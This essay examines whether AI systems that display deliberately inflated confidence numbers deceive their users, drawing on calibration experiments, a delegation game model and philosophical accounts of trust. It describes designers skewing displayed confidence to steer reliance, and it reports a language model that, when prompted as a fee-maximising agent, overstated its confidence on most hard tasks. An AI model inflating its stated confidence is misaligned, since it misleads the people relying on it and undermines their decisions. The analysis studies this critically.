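# Whether Targeting Reliance on an AI Means Targeting Beliefs About Its Trustworthiness

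## Adjusted confidence and the dispute over reliance and belief

Many AI systems attach a confidence level to their answers, such as 85% that a lesion is malignant or 70% that a painting is Baroque. People advised by such a system look at this number when deciding whether to follow its answer or keep their own. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct. Adjusted confidence is a displayed number that a designer has deliberately moved away from the calibrated estimate to change how users respond.

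In some experiments, people gave better answers with the adjusted number than with the calibrated one. Whether the adjustment deceives them is disputed. Designers can say that they target what users do, because people follow good advice too seldom and a higher number gets them to follow it more. Critics answer that people follow a system because they believe it is reliable, so the higher number works by giving them a false belief about how reliable it is.

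Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the formal definition of calibration. Take a rule Φ that sorts cases into groups, and write f_y(x) for the probability that a system assigns to label y in case x. The system is calibrated with respect to Φ if

f_y(x) = P(y | Φ(x)),

which means that the assigned probability equals the frequency of the label within the group to which the case belongs. The everyday sense of the word comes from grouping cases by the system's own confidence, with all the 70% answers in one group and all the 80% answers in another. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of answers. A single answer is right or wrong, and its "70%" describes how often answers of that kind are right. It is also a fairly modest virtue. A system that is right four times in five and marks every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated,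 yet its numbers give the user no help in telling the good answers from the bad ones.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that a displayed probability is both "a statement about the model" and an intervention on the person who reads it. The number that best describes the model may not have the best effect on the reader.

The rest of the dispute depends on distinguishing three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, whatever the user thinks of the system. A driver who doubts her navigation app but takes the turn it recommends is relying on it. *Trust* is an attitude towards a person or system that normally supports reliance, and philosophers disagree about whether it includes a belief. *Deference* is letting a source's answer replace one's own judgement on a question, which goes further than giving the answer some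 weight.

A person who holds a *belief about reliability* thinks, with some degree of confidence, that the system is likely to be right. The belief can be system-level ("this AI gets about 80% of paintings right") or case-level ("it is probably right about this painting"), and a person can revise one without changing the other. *Acceptance* is treating a claim as true when acting or reasoning in some context. For example, a defence lawyer can accept a client's story for the length of a trial without believing it. A *policy* is a standing rule for when to follow a source. A user may adopt one, or an institution may set one, such as a clinic's rule that staff order a biopsy whenever the system displays more than 90%. A *habit* is a learned response that a cue triggers directly, without a fresh judgement about its results, as when someone clicks "accept" because the box has turned green. Acceptance,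 policy and habit matter to the dispute because each might let a person follow a system without believing it reliable.

### The Stanford experiments

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) introduced the idea that a designer might deliberately miscalibrate an AI to benefit its users. It builds on earlier work by Sunita Sah and colleagues, in which people in certain settings made more use of confident advice even when the confidence was uncalibrated. The Stanford group added a procedure in which they fitted a statistical model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the displayed confidence values that would lead the modelled people to the best final answers.

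The data came from crowdworkers who answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: naming the art period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or guessing a person's income level from census details. Each participant placed a pointer on a slider with one answer at each end and "unsure" in the middle. A marker then appeared on the slider showing the AI's advice, and the participant could move the pointer. Pay rose with confidence in right answers and fell with confidence in wrong ones. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate but gave them no feedback on individual questions, so participants could not check during the session whether answers marked 90% were right 90% of the time.

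The researchers presented the advice as the output of an AI, but it came from people and involved no machine-learning system. They averaged the answers of an earlier group who had worked unaided, then added a little random noise for each participant. They wanted advice that was more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, and the averages had that property. The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Participants who believed the label were therefore wrong about what their adviser was before the researchers adjusted any confidence values, but this false belief was not about how often the adviser was right.

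| Task | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed | Accuracy of advice without the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 52.3% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 55.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 34.7% | 78.1% |
| Census | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 47.5% | 78.1% |

The advice was better than the participants' own answers on every task, yet they left about half of their answers unchanged. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modeled the user in two stages. In the activation stage, the person either changes her answer by at least a small amount or ignores the advice. If she changes it, she decides how far to move in the integration stage. The researchers fitted a small neural network to each stage. On participants held out of the fitting, the activation network separated changed from unchanged answers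 reasonably well (an area under the ROC curve above 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The integration network explained 73% of the variance in how far people moved. People were most likely to react when the advice was confidently wrong, because most first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them, and confident contradiction made people move.

Both networks take twelve inputs. Most describe the first answer, the advice and the person's background (age, education, programming experience), but one records whether the person thought the AI or the average unaided person would do better on the task. Participants answered this on a sliding scale before the questions began. The study therefore measured beliefs about the AI, in a coarse and comparative form, and the user model draws on that measure. But the input is fixed from the start, so in the model a displayed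 number can change a person's answer but not her opinion of the AI. The session also ended with further survey questions. In the group's earlier study, which used the same tasks, the closing questions asked how accurate the adviser had been and how much the participant trusted it. The 2022 paper reports no comparison of such answers between people who saw calibrated numbers and people who saw adjusted ones, though one would have helped to settle the present dispute.

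### How the adjustment works

Let p be the calibrated probability of one of the two answers, and let A be its log-odds, A = ln(p / (1 − p)). A is positive when the advice favours that answer, negative when it favours the other, and zero when the advice is evenly split. The usual way to turn A back into a probability is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−A)). Vodrahalli and colleagues replaced it with

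g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))), with α and β at least 0.

When α = 1 and β = 0, the function is the ordinary sigmoid and the user sees the calibrated confidence. Raising α makes the displayed confidence rise faster as the real confidence rises. Raising β increases the minimum confidence displayed for any recommendation. The sign term ensures that the function changes the displayed confidence without changing which answer the AI recommends.

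The values α = 1 and β = 1 illustrate the effect, though they are not the fitted values. A calibrated confidence of 0.70 has log-odds of ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85. Adding β gives 1.85, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.85)) is about 0.86, so the user sees 86% when the calibrated figure is 70%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so 7 to 3 becomes a little over 6 to 1. The same setting raises 0.55 to 0.77 but 0.90 only to 0.96, so the distortion in percentage points is largest when the AI is least confident. No recommendation appears with less than 73% confidence.

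To choose α and β, the researchers ran the recorded interactions through the user model. For each one they computed a loss, which is small when the final answer is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong. With probability 1 − f_act the modelled person keeps her first answer r₁, and with probability f_act she moves to a new answer f_int, so the expected loss on a question with true label y is

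L(r₁, y) · (1 − f_act) + L(f_int, y) · f_act,

where f_act and f_int both depend on the number that g displays. Gradient descent then adjusted α and β to make the sum of these losses as small as possible, while the user model stayed fixed. The fitted β came out large, and the fitted curve jumps at the point where the AI is undecided. The researchers read the jump as a sign that advice is of little use to people until it reaches a certain level of confidence.

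A simplified case from the same paper shows why overstating confidence can help. Suppose a person follows advice only when its displayed confidence exceeds her own by more than 0.10, and then adopts the displayed confidence as her own. She is 0.70 sure of her answer, and the calibrated advice favours the other answer at 0.75. She keeps her answer, though the other is more likely to be right. If the display shows 0.81, she switches, but she is then 0.81 sure of an answer that warrants only 0.75. When the calibrated confidence is close to 0.5, this overconfidence does more harm than the switch does good, so it is best to display the calibrated number unchanged.

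### What happened with real users

For the test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly assigned them to calibrated or adjusted advice. They dropped the random noise, which put the accuracy of the advice at 90% for Art, 87% for Cities and 78% for the other two tasks. They mention no other changes, so these participants presumably also read that the AI was about 80% accurate, which was ten points too low for Art.

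Accuracy and confidence in the correct answer rose more with the adjusted advice on nearly all tasks, and people changed their answers somewhat more often, by 3.3% on average. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) put the gain in accuracy at about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. The gains were larger for Art and Cities, where the advice was best. A replication in the United Kingdom tested 50 participants on each of those two tasks, using the function fitted to American data. Accuracy was higher with the adjusted advice by 8.5 points for Art, 1.7 for Cities and 5.2 overall.

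The groups were small, roughly 25 people per version of each task, and the researchers report significance for the comparison only after pooling the two countries (p = 0.009 for accuracy, far smaller for confidence). The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. The conditions were also favourable, since the adviser outperformed the people it advised, none of them were experts, and no one used the system long enough to learn how it behaved. Overstating the confidence of a mediocre adviser should produce the opposite result. Even so, Nalisnick and colleagues still cite the finding, with one other study, against the assumption that better-calibrated numbers make for better assistance.

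In a smaller follow-up on the painting task, one group saw a marker that always stood at 95% of the way to the favoured end of the slider, whatever the AI's real confidence. After allowing for differences in first answers, that group gained about as much accuracy from the advice as the group with the fitted function (29.1 points against 28.5), and both gained more than the group with calibrated numbers (19.0). Each group had only 24 to 28 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the constant marker did about as well as the optimised function even though people couldn't use it to judge which answers to follow. This suggests that the benefit came almost entirely from getting people to use good advice more, rather than from helping them pick out the best of it.

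The researchers openly acknowledge the ethical problem with changing the AI's confidence, which is that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user". They add that the methods are not currently suitable for practical use and that they aimed to show why designers should model the people who use AI. Later in the paper, they argue a little more boldly that the approach could be deployed given an accurate enough model of human behaviour.

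They also suggest a gentler description of the adjustment as a nudge, a term from behavioural economics for a change in presentation that steers a choice without removing any option. People have poor intuitions about probability, so a user who reads 0.7 may not grasp what it means, and a higher number may help. James Zou, the senior researcher, gave a similar explanation to Stanford HAI. He said that overstated numbers are closer to how people think about confidence, since an adviser has to be pretty sure before anyone takes the advice seriously. On this account, the display works like a translation into the user's own scale. This conflicts with the description of the display as misleading, because a good translation leaves the reader with the right idea.

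### The critics' argument

A defender of adjusted confidence can point to the loss function. It scores the user's final answers and has no term for what she thinks of the AI. The critics hold that the way from the displayed number to the final answer runs through her opinion of the AI regardless. Their argument has four steps:

1. Users rely on a system because they believe it reliable enough.
2. The adjusted number changes how much they rely on it by changing that belief.
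3. The changed belief is false.
4. So whoever targets reliance by adjusting the number targets a belief, and makes it false.

In the painting task, the AI might favour Baroque with a calibrated confidence of 0.70 while the system displays 86%. On this account, a participant who leans towards Renaissance sees the 86%, concludes that the AI is very likely right about this painting, and switches. Only about 70% of the answers displayed at 86% are correct, so she switches because she overestimates the AI's reliability by about 16 points.

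Considerable evidence supports the premise about why people rely on AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews several experiments in which participants relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate, or that they had seen to be more accurate. Theorists build the same assumption into their models. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), the user hands a task to the AI when she puts its chance of success above a threshold. In the Stanford group's earlier study, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), people who thought their adviser better suited to the task were more likely to change their answers, though among those who did, the belief had no detectable effect on how far they moved. This work shows that beliefs about an AI often influence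 reliance, but not that they always do.

The claim about how the number affects people's answers is harder to establish, because experimenters observe only the number shown and the answer given. It is plausible, since people often use an AI's confidence score as a direct indicator of reliability, as *Learning to Trust* (2026) notes from earlier research. The Stanford researchers themselves warned in 2021 that manipulating how people use advice could leave them with "miscalibrated beliefs about the AI", which is close to what the critics allege. But in one experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people adopted the advice more often as the displayed confidence rose, while their ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly.

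Whether adjusted confidence creates a false belief depends on which belief the critics mean. Participants had read that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and an inflated figure on one painting need not change that belief about the system. The critics' argument requires a false belief about this particular answer, or about answers that carry this number. The conclusion also adds a claim about the designer's aim that the premises do not contain, and a designer may reply that she foresees the belief without aiming at it.

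The dispute matters because many definitions of deception require a false belief. If adjusted confidence can lead users to rely on a system without giving them a false belief, it may still be objectionable, but it would not be deception under those definitions.

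## How beliefs about accuracy produce reliance

A simple argument supports the premise that users rely on a system because they believe it is reliable. Someone who wants the right answer benefits from following an adviser only when the adviser is right, so she needs some view of how likely the adviser is to be right before following it makes sense. Arghal and colleagues express this argument as a formula in their model, the Confidence Game. The formula also includes every factor besides belief that can lead a rational person to rely on a machine.

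### The reliance threshold

A user has a task to complete, such as a feature that a software engineer must add to a program. She can do it herself, which costs effort e and always succeeds. Or she can pay a fee c, smaller than e, to hand it to an AI agent, which may fail. A completed task is worth r to her. If she believes the agent will succeed with probability p, she expects r − e from doing the task herself and rp − c from delegating it. Delegating pays better when

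rp − c > r − e, or p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. The fraction (e − c)/r is what she saves by delegating, as a share of the value of success. It equals the largest risk of failure that the saving can make up for.

Suppose that e = 10, c = 2 and r = 20. Delegating saves her 8, which is 40% of 20, so she can tolerate a 40% risk of failure and the threshold is 0.6. If she believes the agent will succeed with probability 0.7, she expects 14 − 2 = 12 from delegating, against 10 from doing the work herself. If she believes the probability is 0.5, she expects 8 from delegating, so she does the work herself. Arghal and colleagues use the same proportions in their simulations, with every amount divided by 20.

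In the formula, p is the user's estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. A user who thinks the agent succeeds 70% of the time will delegate even if it actually succeeds 30% of the time. If the fee, the effort and the value of success are fixed, the only way to get her to delegate more is to raise p, which is why the critics think that targeting reliance means targeting belief.

If she succeeds on her own with probability q, rather than always, doing the task herself is worth rq − e, and the threshold becomes q − (e − c)/r. At q = 0.9, the example's threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. When effort and fee are equal, she should rely on the AI if it is more likely than she is to be right. Self-confidence should therefore reduce reliance about as much as belief in the AI increases it.

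### Two beliefs about the agent

The user in the Confidence Game does not take the agent's stated confidence at face value, because she is unsure how honest or able the agent is. In the simulations, the agent succeeds on 85% of the tasks that are easy for it and 15% of the hard ones. It knows whether a task is easy or hard, and it reports one of those two numbers as its confidence. An honest agent reports the true number, while a strategic agent reports whichever will earn it more in fees over time. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy.

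The user holds a belief about honesty (h, the probability that the agent is honest) and a belief about ability (μ, the probability that it is able). When the agent reports 85%, the task may be easy, or a strategic agent may be bluffing about a hard one. The *trust index* is the ratio between the probabilities of these two cases:

Ψ = P(the task is easy) / P(the task is hard and the agent is strategic).

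Despite its name, the index includes no attitude towards the agent other than these beliefs. If h and μ are both 0.5, the user expects half of all tasks to be easy and a quarter to be hard tasks handled by a strategic agent, so the index is 2. With a reliance threshold of 0.6, she acts on a report of 85% only if the index is at least 1.8. She therefore delegates, though only just, since she puts the chance of success at about 62%. If h were 0.4, the index would be 1.67 and her estimate 59%, so she would keep the task even though the agent still reports 85%.

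Each round changes both beliefs. The table shows the results of Arghal and colleagues' updating rule for a user who starts with h and μ at 0.5, assuming that strategic agents always report 85%.

| What the user sees | Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that the agent is able | Trust index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Report of 85%, then success | 0.46 | 0.75 | 3.2 |
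| Report of 85%, then failure | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Report of 15%, so she does the task herself | 1.00 | 0.20 | Infinite |

A success makes her think better of the agent's ability and slightly worse of its honesty, because strategic agents send the 85% report more often than honest ones do. A failure lowers both beliefs and ends the delegation. A report of 15% proves that the agent is honest, since no strategic agent would send it here, but it also suggests that the agent is weak.

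When the user's belief in the agent's ability is high enough, she may delegate no matter what the agent reports. Arghal and colleagues call this *blind trust*. Suppose she is 90% sure that the agent is able and 50% sure that it is honest. Before any report, she puts the chance of success at 67%, which is already above the threshold. Now suppose that strategic agents report the opposite of the truth, since they lose nothing by it if she delegates anyway. Because honest and strategic agents are equally common, the reports carry no information, so her estimate stays at 67% and she delegates after either report. If 90% of agents were honest, she would no longer delegate after every report. The task would be hard about three times in four when the agent reported 15%, and she would then put the chance of success at only about 32%.

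Given these beliefs, blind trust is only one of the stable outcomes. In another, strategic agents always report 85% and the user delegates only when she sees that number. Under blind trust, the reported confidence doesn't affect the user's decision, but she is still acting on a belief about the agent's ability, which fits the critics' premise about why people rely on AI.

Because users' beliefs affect whether they delegate, an agent paid by the task also has a reason to inflate its confidence. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be a stable outcome in a two-round version of the game. If users took every report to be honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. They then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, play the agent, telling it its true chance of success and instructing it to maximise its fees. On 56% of the tasks where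 its true chance was 15%, it claimed 85%. The prompt also described it as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true, so the result is evidence of how the model responds to an incentive, not of what it does unprompted. A simulated user who believed its reports lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent.

### Beliefs inferred from choices

These simulations replace the human user with a rule that computes the best choice from h, μ and the report. The report does not directly affect the user's payoff, so it can change the user's choice only by changing p, except at an exact tie, where the user may choose either option. The critics' claim that a displayed number works through belief therefore holds in the model by assumption, and the model is not evidence that it holds for people. The model does make the claim more precise. If a person decides by weighing expected payoffs,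 a number that does not change e, c or r can influence her only through p.

An observer can use the formula to work backwards from a user's choices to a belief about accuracy, but the user may not actually hold that belief. Suppose a user with e = 10 and r = 20 delegates when the fee is 2 and stops when it rises to 4. Her threshold was 0.6 at the lower fee and 0.7 at the higher one, so the formula places her belief between them. By changing the fee in smaller steps, the observer could narrow it down to 0.65, say. But this method works for anyone whose choices are orderly enough, so it would assign the same 0.65 to a man who has never thought about the agent's accuracy and simply refuses to pay more than 3 for help.

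One can interpret the 0.65 as a mental state that causes the choices. A person in that state would also bet on the agent at suitable odds and be a little surprised if it failed three times in a row. Alternatively, one can interpret it as shorthand for when she delegates, without making any further claim about her mental state.

On the shorthand reading, the critics' premise is true but doesn't establish deception. Everyone who relies on a system counts as believing it reliable enough, including someone who has never thought about it. Saying that an adjusted number gives a user a false belief then means only that she delegates more often than the real odds justify, which a designer could accept without admitting to deception. The critics need belief to be a real state of mind, and in that sense their premise might be false of some users.

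Some philosophers would reject this choice, because they hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. This view helps the critics less than it might seem to, because the relevant dispositions include what a person would say, what she would bet on and what would surprise her. A record of when she delegates is therefore not enough to establish what she believes, and the premise still needs evidence from outside the choices it is meant to explain.

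### Changing reliance and leaving belief alone

Belief is only one of four quantities in the formula. Suppose a user believes the agent will succeed with probability 0.55. At a fee of 2, she expects 11 − 2 = 9 from delegating and 10 from doing the task herself, so she doesn't delegate. If the provider cuts the fee to 0, the threshold drops to 0.5 and she expects 11 from delegating, so she delegates even though her belief is still 0.55.

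| Change | Threshold | Does a user who believes 0.55 delegate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (e = 10, c = 2, r = 20) | 0.60 | No |
| Fee cut to 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Effort of doing the task herself raised to 12 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Value of success lowered to 16 | 0.50 | Yes |

Defaults can affect reliance in the same way as effort. If the software fills in the AI's answer in advance and removing it takes 2 units of effort, doing the task herself takes the user 12 units instead of 10. She may then leave the AI's answer in place even though her opinion of the AI hasn't changed. An observer who saw her start to delegate but didn't know about the default would wrongly conclude that her opinion of the AI had risen.

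Researchers who study human-AI decisions know that people can rely on a system without having a high opinion of it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of when people rely on AI advice correctly, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may have to rely on a system she does not trust highly.

Outside the model, these levers may also change beliefs. Users may assume a free service is poor, or read a default as a recommendation. Experiments can have a similar problem. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study with 180 participants by Achref Doula and colleagues, in which the AI signalled its uncertainty by the same rule throughout. Adding feedback on each item and a scoring rule for the user roughly halved how often people accepted wrong recommendations without checking them. The scoring rule changed users' payoffs, but the feedback may also have changed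 their beliefs, so the result cannot be attributed to payoffs alone.

Cutting the fee and raising the user's belief also affect her payoff differently. Suppose her estimate of 0.55 is accurate. After the fee cut, she expects 11 from delegating and gets 11 on average. If the provider instead keeps the fee at 2 and displays a number that raises her belief to 0.65, she still expects 11 but gets 9 on average, less than the 10 she would get by doing the task herself. But if the true chance is 0.65 and her estimate of 0.55 is too low, the displayed number leads her to delegate and raises her average payoff from 10 to 11. Participants in the Stanford experiments were closer to this second case, since they followed good advice too rarely.

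Designers are therefore right that they can target reliance without targeting belief. This does not yet justify adjusting the AI's confidence number, because that number does not change the fee, the effort or the value of success. To use this defence, a designer has to show that the number can affect people other than by changing their beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

### Measured beliefs and actual choices

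*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the critics' premise more directly by asking 240 adults in the United States what they believed and then observing what they did. The participants made 7,200 choices in total.

Each participant completed ten items in each of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel, and 90% on pictures. Each grammar item only required judging whether a sentence was correct, so the AI did worse than chance on that task.

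Before each task, participants rated their confidence in their own ability and the chance that the AI would get the next item right, both from 0 to 100. They then chose, item by item, whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer. After each choice, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then gave both ratings again. Unlike the user in the Confidence Game, they found out how the AI had done even when they had not delegated.

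Participants changed their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction but too little. Biswas and colleagues compared these changes with a Bayesian rule that treats a belief as an imagined record of past answers. If someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time and her record contains ten answers, it has seven right and three wrong. Another wrong answer makes it seven out of eleven, or 64%, so she should lower her estimate by about 6 points. The length of the record was based on how far participants had said a single right or wrong answer would move them. On average, they moved 52% as far as the rule required, and between 47% and 49% under looser criteria for which responses to include. A mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy would therefore take longer to correct than it should.

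Opinions of the AI also seemed to carry over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than others began the next, unrelated task with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as a general impression of the AI that users take with them. An analysis in the appendix that compares each participant only with herself weakens this interpretation, because the carry-over shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10 and is no longer statistically significant. This check is weak because each person changed tasks only twice, but much of the effect may come from some people being more optimistic about AI throughout.

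The higher a participant's last stated belief in the AI, the more likely she was to let it answer. The coefficient in the main logistic regression was 1.82, with belief scaled from 0 to 1, and an alternative method gave 1.67. At 1.82, a belief 10 points higher multiplies the odds of delegating by about 1.2, so someone who would have delegated half the time would delegate about 55% of the time. A belief of 90% rather than 50% roughly doubles the odds. This result bears most directly on the critics' premise, which predicts such a connection. The researchers measured belief separately from the choice to delegate.

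Belief and delegation are less tightly connected than the threshold formula suggests. Under a strict threshold, people would jump from never delegating to always delegating, but delegation rose gradually with stated belief. Each person could still have a threshold, because thresholds differ between people and stated beliefs are imprecise. The task also mattered. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions, which is as large as the effect of a 65-point difference in belief. Effort and self-confidence, which the regression did not include, may explain some of the gap.

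According to the paper's introduction, self-confidence does not help predict delegation once beliefs are taken into account, but according to its abstract, confidence reduces reliance when beliefs are held constant. The reported results support the abstract. Self-confidence had a coefficient of −1.08 on its own and −1.54 when belief was added to the model, where belief had a coefficient of 1.92. On the first item of each task, the effect of self-confidence was not significant, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

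The abstract says that beliefs about the AI, rather than self-confidence, primarily drive delegation, which overstates the difference. Both coefficients have standard errors of about 0.3, so they are close to equal and opposite. This is roughly what the extended threshold formula predicts for people who compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. Among people who stated the same belief, those with a greater general tendency to trust automation also delegated more. That effect only just reached significance, but it is a hint that trust may affect delegation in ways that beliefs about accuracy do not capture.

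It is unclear how much of this relationship is causal, because Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs and did not assign them at random. Someone who likes new technology might both rate the AI highly and enjoy handing it work, without the rating causing the delegation. The regressions on delegation do not rule this out, because they do not compare each participant only with herself, and the carry-over result shows how much that restriction can change a finding. The researchers could have tested for causation by randomly assigning participants to hear, truthfully, about either a good or a bad run of the AI's past answers, and then comparing how often each group delegated.

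Asking participants about their beliefs may have strengthened the link between belief and reliance. Participants estimated the AI's chance of getting the next item right just before deciding whether to let it answer that item. Giving an estimate of 80% gives a participant a reason to delegate that she might not have thought of otherwise, and she may also want to act consistently with her estimate. Outside the laboratory, few people estimate an AI's accuracy before each use. A second group that made the same choices without being asked about their beliefs would have shown whether the questions affected those choices.

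The experiment's largest limitation for this dispute is that the AI never displayed a confidence number. Participants also decided before seeing its answer, so they could use only their opinion of how good it was at that kind of task. An adjusted number, by contrast, appears next to a particular answer and applies to it. The experiment gives good support to the critics' claim that beliefs about an AI's accuracy affect reliance, but it did not test whether a displayed number changes reliance by changing those beliefs.

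## Whether trusting a source requires believing it reliable

If the critics' first premise followed from what trust is, they would not need experiments to support it. If nobody can trust a source without believing it reliable, then everyone who trusts an AI believes it reliable, and a designer who increases people's trust by adjusting a number also strengthens that belief. Philosophers who defend a *doxastic* account of trust (from the Greek for belief) come close to this view. They hold that trusting someone entails a belief about that person, such as that she is trustworthy. Defenders of *non-doxastic* accounts agree that trust often comes with such a belief but deny that it has to. Both sides have argued mostly about trust between people, so their conclusions may not hold for a number on a screen.

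### What trust adds to reliance

Philosophers usually treat trust as a special kind of reliance. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference with two examples. Stan, a thief, has watched a homeowner leave at 9am and return at 7pm every Monday for a month, and he plans to burgle her house next Monday. He relies on her to keep to her routine, but he doesn't trust her to. Brendan, who is chronically ill, trusts his doctor of 15 years when he sees her about a new pain. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, treats the possibility of betrayal as the mark of trust. Brendan could feel betrayed if his doctor neglected him, but Stan could only be disappointed if the homeowner stayed in.

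The political theorist Russell Hardin held that to trust someone is to believe that she will act in a certain way because she counts your interests among her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, he thought of rational trust as a rough estimate of someone's trustworthiness that one corrects as new evidence comes in. The user in the Confidence Game similarly revises her beliefs after every round.

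Hieronymi argues that you trust someone to do something only to the extent that you believe she will do it. Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend for dinner, and then learn that all her other friends are celebrating at her favourite restaurant that evening. You doubt that she will turn up, but you go anyway. If she arrives and hears about this, she will notice your doubt more than your decision to "trust" her. Hieronymi calls what you did *entrusting*, which means putting something you value in another person's hands despite your doubts. Full trust includes the belief that the person will do what you trust her to do.

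In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Keren holds that the truster must believe the other person is trustworthy, meaning competent, well disposed and responsive to the truster's dependence. Applied to an AI, the belief Hieronymi requires would be close to a case-level belief (that the AI will be right this time). The belief Keren requires would be closer to a system-level one, though he ties trustworthiness to a particular task.

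On the non-doxastic side, Karen Jones describes trust as an emotional attitude. The truster is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence, and expects her to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Richard Holton describes trust as reliance from the *participant stance*, the attitude we take towards people we hold responsible and might resent or thank. In his best-known example, a student in a drama class falls backwards for her classmates to catch. Holton says she may be quite unsure that they will catch her and still decide to trust them. Nobody can simply decide to believe something, so if she can decide to trust, her trust doesn't include the belief that they will catch her. Hieronymi replies that the student either concludes that they will catch her, which is trust, or remains in doubt and falls anyway, which is entrusting.

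Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, holds that to trust someone is to rely on her and to expect her to treat your reliance as a reason to do what you are relying on her to do. To expect this is to think well of her, and so to presume that she is trustworthy. He distinguishes this presumption from a belief because evidence constrains it less tightly.

### Three arguments against a belief requirement

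One argument against treating trust as a belief is that trust resists evidence, whereas a belief ought to respond to whatever evidence there is. If you trust a friend to distribute money to the needy and someone accuses her of embezzling it, you will tend to reject the accusation without weighing the evidence for and against her. Jones compares this to emotion, which makes some facts stand out and hides others.

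Keren's reply uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a *preemptive reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. When an officer orders a soldier to hold a position, the order gives the soldier a reason to stay and a reason not to act on his own view of whether staying is wise. Keren argues that trust involves preemptive reasons against taking precautions. Suppose a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a full till and switches on a security camera in case he steals. She doesn't really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. If she switches it on only to make a training video, doing so shows no lack of trust. If she means to switch it on in case he steals but is so nervous about him that she forgets, leaving it off doesn't show trust. Whether she trusts him depends on whether she sees his trustworthiness as a reason not to guard against him.

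Looking for evidence is one way of guarding against someone, so a person who thinks she has a reason not to do so will pay less attention to signs that her trust is misplaced. Keren imagines a parent at the theatre who has heard that little Johnny was crying and says that they can trust Sarah, the babysitter, so they should stop thinking about it. The parent's belief about Sarah explains why the parent resists the evidence. This explanation works better for evidence the parent could go and look for than for evidence already in front of her. An employer's reason not to install a camera doesn't show that a film of an employee stealing is fake. But trust resists evidence only up to a point, and most people would stop trusting the employee once they had seen the film.

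The second argument is that thinking about trust can destroy it. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper began much of the modern debate, called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy. A well-founded belief, by contrast, should grow stronger when its grounds are examined. Keren considers examining one's reasons for trust a precaution in itself. Someone who keeps going over her reasons for trusting her husband is guarding against him, and to that extent she has stopped trusting him.

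That explains why trust and inspection don't go together, but not why trust doesn't return when the evidence turns out to be good. Keren answers that people are trustworthy partly because others trust them. A husband who notices his wife's suspicion may become less willing to live up to her trust, and she can foresee this. The explanation doesn't apply to a diagnostic system, which doesn't become less accurate when a doctor looks up its error rate. If she finds that it has been right in 95% of similar cases, she has good reason to keep following it.

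The third argument concerns what philosophers call *therapeutic trust*, which is trusting someone in order to make her more trustworthy. For example, parents might leave their teenage daughter in charge of the house, although she has let them down before, because they hope their trust will make her more responsible. They seem to trust her without believing that she will look after the house.

Keren admits that preemptive reasons don't help much here and offers two other replies. First, belief and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so the parents may believe to some extent that their daughter is somewhat trustworthy, and trust her to that extent. Second, if they have grave doubts, they may only be acting as if they trusted her. He illustrates the difference with Mrs Barnes, who has always suspected her faithful husband. After counselling, she behaves exactly as a trusting wife would and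 feels optimistic about him, but she still thinks her doubts are justified. If he found out, he could fairly complain that she doesn't trust him. She has the optimism that Jones describes but seems to lack the belief that he is trustworthy.

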